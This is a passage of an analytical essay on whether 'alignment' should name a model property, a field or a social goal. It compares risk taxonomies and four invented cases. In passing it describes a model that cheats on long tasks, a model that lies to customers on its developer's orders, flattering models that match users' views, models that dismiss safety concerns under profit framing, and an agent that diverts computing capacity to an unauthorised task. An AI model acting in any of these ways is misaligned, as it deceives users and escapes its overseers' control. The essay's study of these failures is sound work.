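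Kroll and colleagues want a similar change in AI safety. They define an AI system so broadly that it includes a company's incentives, its review procedures and the economic pressures on it. Their warning signs include companies that reward staff for releases and growth, and safety reviewers who cannot veto a launch.

But Kroll and colleagues use "alignment" more narrowly. They list it with robustness and interpretability among the methods that work on a component, and they warn that a good score on an alignment benchmark does not establish that a system is safe. They also cite Khlaaf, who regards alignment methods as descriptions of how a model functions, not as safety measures. In one passage they allow that people can assess alignment, like bias or robustness, for either a component or a whole system, so they don't rule out a broader use. Their warning depends on the narrow use, however,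 because if "alignment" covered the company's incentives, they could not say that an aligned model may be unsafe because of those incentives. Leveson needed separate words for reliability and safety for the same reason.

A term that covered everything would also be hard to measure. In one test of flattery, users told a model whether they liked an argument before asking for its opinion, and the model's evaluation matched the user's view 80 percent of the time. Researchers can repeat that test after retraining the model, but they would need emails, minutes and interviews to judge whether the company was candid. A single alignment rating that combined the two could rise because the model had improved, even if the company had become more secretive.

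LaCroix himself argues that nobody can measure misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, even in principle. Measuring the gap between the stand-in and the true goal would require an exact statement of the true goal, and developers who had one could have used it to build a better stand-in. This problem is smaller for the narrow meaning, because researchers can test for flattery without a complete theory of what people value.

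Different failures also need different remedies, which can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. Using "alignment" to mean that the model, its users and its developer are all behaving well makes this trade-off hard to describe, because the term no longer separates misalignment from misuse. Misconduct needs other remedies, since retraining a model doesn't stop an executive from hiding a test result.

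A wider meaning could weaken the accountability its supporters want to strengthen. Calling a company "misaligned with the public" can make a lie sound like a technical fault, and blurs Vaughan's distinction between mistake and misconduct. Deception and negligence have legal definitions that a prosecutor can use. Researchers also already have a name for the broader subject. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) uses the title term for the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. Supporters can reply that the separate name is part of the problem, because it lets alignment researchers leave the company's conduct to somebody else.

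### Sorting risks by their causes

In 2019, analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division focused attention on "the last step in a causal chain", either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective, in which analysts examine how AI changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how existing ones affect decisions about AI.

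They illustrated the effects of technology with Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this contributed to the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. They used the Uber crash as an example of incentives affecting AI. They compared such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. They wanted this perspective to complement the existing categories, and they still called the Uber crash an accident.

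The structural category in later classifications comes from their article. One of these classifications appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) about preventing severe harm from very capable AI. The paper groups risks by the kind of remedy each needs.

| Area | What happens | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm with the system, against the developer's intent | Security, restricted access and monitoring |
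| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Better oversight during training, and controls that limit the damage if training fails |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or systems interact to cause harm, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it | New norms and institutions |

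Shah and colleagues treat alignment as a property of the model. They argue that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on particular inputs, whereas the other three areas require examining the wider setting. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include any reason for the harm that is present in the model or its training, such as a reward for flattery, even if the model could not put it into words. They acknowledge that they define misalignment more narrowly than much of the literature does, and that their four areas overlap and are not exhaustive.

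The paper's four areas leave out harm that a developer intends. The paper defines both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent, so a dishonest developer fits neither. An AI company wrote this classification, and it omits bad intent by AI companies. There is an innocent explanation, since the paper describes technical precautions for developers to take, and a dishonest developer might not take them. But a regulator should not adopt the four areas as a complete list.

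The 2025 definition of structural risk is also narrower than the original idea. It would exclude the Uber crash, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used to show why structure matters, because switching on one car's emergency brake would have prevented it. A reckless decision by a single company can fall outside the definition for the same reason.

Negligence is hard to place as well. One commenter on an online post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took it to be about harm that is negligent but unintended, which would fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Safety researchers use "accident" in a similar way. Shah added that "structural" sounds more as if no one in particular was at fault. If so, calling a company's recklessness structural may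 excuse it.

### Separate names, with organizational causes for each

As a middle position between widening the term and leaving developer conduct to another field, an analyst can keep separate names for the kinds of failure and record how the developer made each one more likely. For example, the analyst would classify the flattering GPT-4o update as misalignment and list the decision to launch it despite the testers' doubts as an organizational cause.

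Grey and Segerie (2025) come close to this in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, according to who or what is primarily responsible. They also list "risk amplifiers", such as races between companies and corporate indifference to known dangers, which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Their definition of misuse includes corporations that deliberately use AI to cause harm, so it could cover the dishonest developer.

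Barkett and colleagues also treat drift within AI companies as a separate danger from misaligned models, and direct their remedies at the companies. They want safety staff to report to people who are not responsible for meeting release dates, and managers to answer safety objections in writing, changes that retraining a model would not bring about.

Keeping the problems separate can also clarify how they are connected. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which an AI agent diverts some of a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised task. The agent's misalignment with the owners' objectives reduces the firm's output and profit, so the owners have a reason to care about it. But if the diversion also harms other firms, investors in AI capacity may not account for all of that harm. A regulator could change the investors' incentives without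 knowing how to change the agent's objectives, and an engineer could do the reverse.

The main weakness of the middle position is that investigators may leave the organizational part blank, as Ezell and colleagues' framework would let them do, or write only "commercial pressure". To prevent this, a company or regulator could require investigators to name specific organizational causes, or to state that they found none and list what they examined. Investigators must be free to find none, because otherwise they would go too far in looking for remote causes, as Reason feared.

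### Four cases

Four invented cases show where the three positions differ.

1. A company sells a model to hospitals without testing its knowledge of drug doses. The model does its best to follow the doctors' instructions and the company's rules, but recommends a dangerous dose.
2. A company uses every test it knows of, brings in outside reviewers and gives them time to work. After release, the model turns out to cheat on long tasks in a way that no available test could have revealed.
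3. A company knows that its product is dangerous and instructs its model to tell customers that it is safe. The model does so.
4. A user tricks a model into helping with an attack on a hospital's computers. The company knew about the trick and had put off fixing it to meet a launch date.

| Case | Narrow meaning | Wide meaning | Separate names, with organizational causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, reckless release | No alignment failure | Alignment failure by the company | Mistake by the model; cause: release without testing |
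| Misaligned model, careful company | Alignment failure | Alignment failure in the model but not in the company | Misalignment; no organizational cause found |
| Faithful model, dishonest developer | No alignment failure | Alignment failure by the company | Misconduct by the developer, using an aligned model |
| User's attack, weak safeguards | No alignment failure | Alignment failure by the company, as well as misuse | Misuse by the user; cause: the company left a known weakness unfixed |

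In the hospital case, the narrow meaning would let the company truthfully advertise its model as aligned, which a buyer could easily take to mean safe. The wide meaning would rule out that claim, but an engineer who hears of an "alignment failure" may start adjusting the model's goals, which were fine. The model needed better medical knowledge, and the company needed to test it before selling it.

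The careful company is the hardest case for the wide meaning. If alignment covers both the model and the developer's conduct, people have to say which of the two failed, and they are then using the narrow meaning again for the model. Investigators may also be tempted to judge this case in hindsight. To argue that the company should have waited for better tests, they would need a reason that was available before the release.

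The dishonest developer is the hardest case for the narrow meaning of alignment, because a model better aligned with this developer's wishes would lie more convincingly. The developer may not have to order the model to lie. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that models dismissed safety concerns more often in borderline cases when a single sentence named profitability as their primary objective. Even mild wording such as "sound business judgment" had this effect. The experiment used a simplified business scenario with one document per trial, so it may not show how models would behave in a real company.

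The paper calls this an alignment failure and rejects the view that the models were just following instructions, because organizations that ask for profit do not intend or endorse the result. This is a good argument about a careless company, but it does not apply to the dishonest developer, who does endorse the result and whose purpose was itself at fault.

Calling the hospital attack "misuse" is accurate but puts all the attention on the user. That may be enough for the police, but the company's regulator also needs to know about the delayed fix, because the next attacker can use the same trick. The middle position includes both the misuse and the delay without suggesting that the company and the attacker did the same kind of thing.

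### A property, a field or a goal

The middle position fits these cases best, but it will not satisfy everyone, because people define "alignment" differently. Shah and colleagues use the word for a property of a system. In that sense, a manager's decision can cause a model to be misaligned, or allow a misaligned model to be released, but the decision itself is not misalignment.

People also use "alignment" for a field of work, as in "alignment team". A field can include anything that helps its members do their job. Vaughan, a sociologist, contributed to the study of shuttle accidents, and no one had to describe O-ring erosion as a social process to include her work. An alignment team could hire someone to study release decisions, and the history of safety science suggests that it should.

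Some papers use "alignment" to mean a social goal. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) treats any system that affects the future, including local governments and the United Nations, as a possible means of alignment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies "misalignment" to whole social systems, and lists AI companies' resistance to regulation among the incentives that push toward misalignment. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) calls alignment a governance challenge that people must manage for as long as a system operates. Despite its title, *Institutional AI* (2026) does not use this social meaning. It treats alignment as a property of a group of AI agents working under shared rules, and the developer's conduct is a separate matter.

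Safety science gives little support for using "alignment" to name the social goal, because the field already calls that goal "safety". But the two sides disagree more about the word than about what needs to be done. LaCroix says his account complements technical work, and Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture", with effective governance as the other half.

LaCroix does raise one objection that applies to the narrow meaning. If alignment means pursuing the goals that people intend, someone has to say which people. Shah and colleagues choose the developer, which is reasonable for engineers but not neutral. Developers could meet this objection without widening the term if they always said whom a model is aligned with. The company in the third case would then have to describe its model as aligned with the company's instructions, and customers would have no reason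 to take that as a promise about their own safety.
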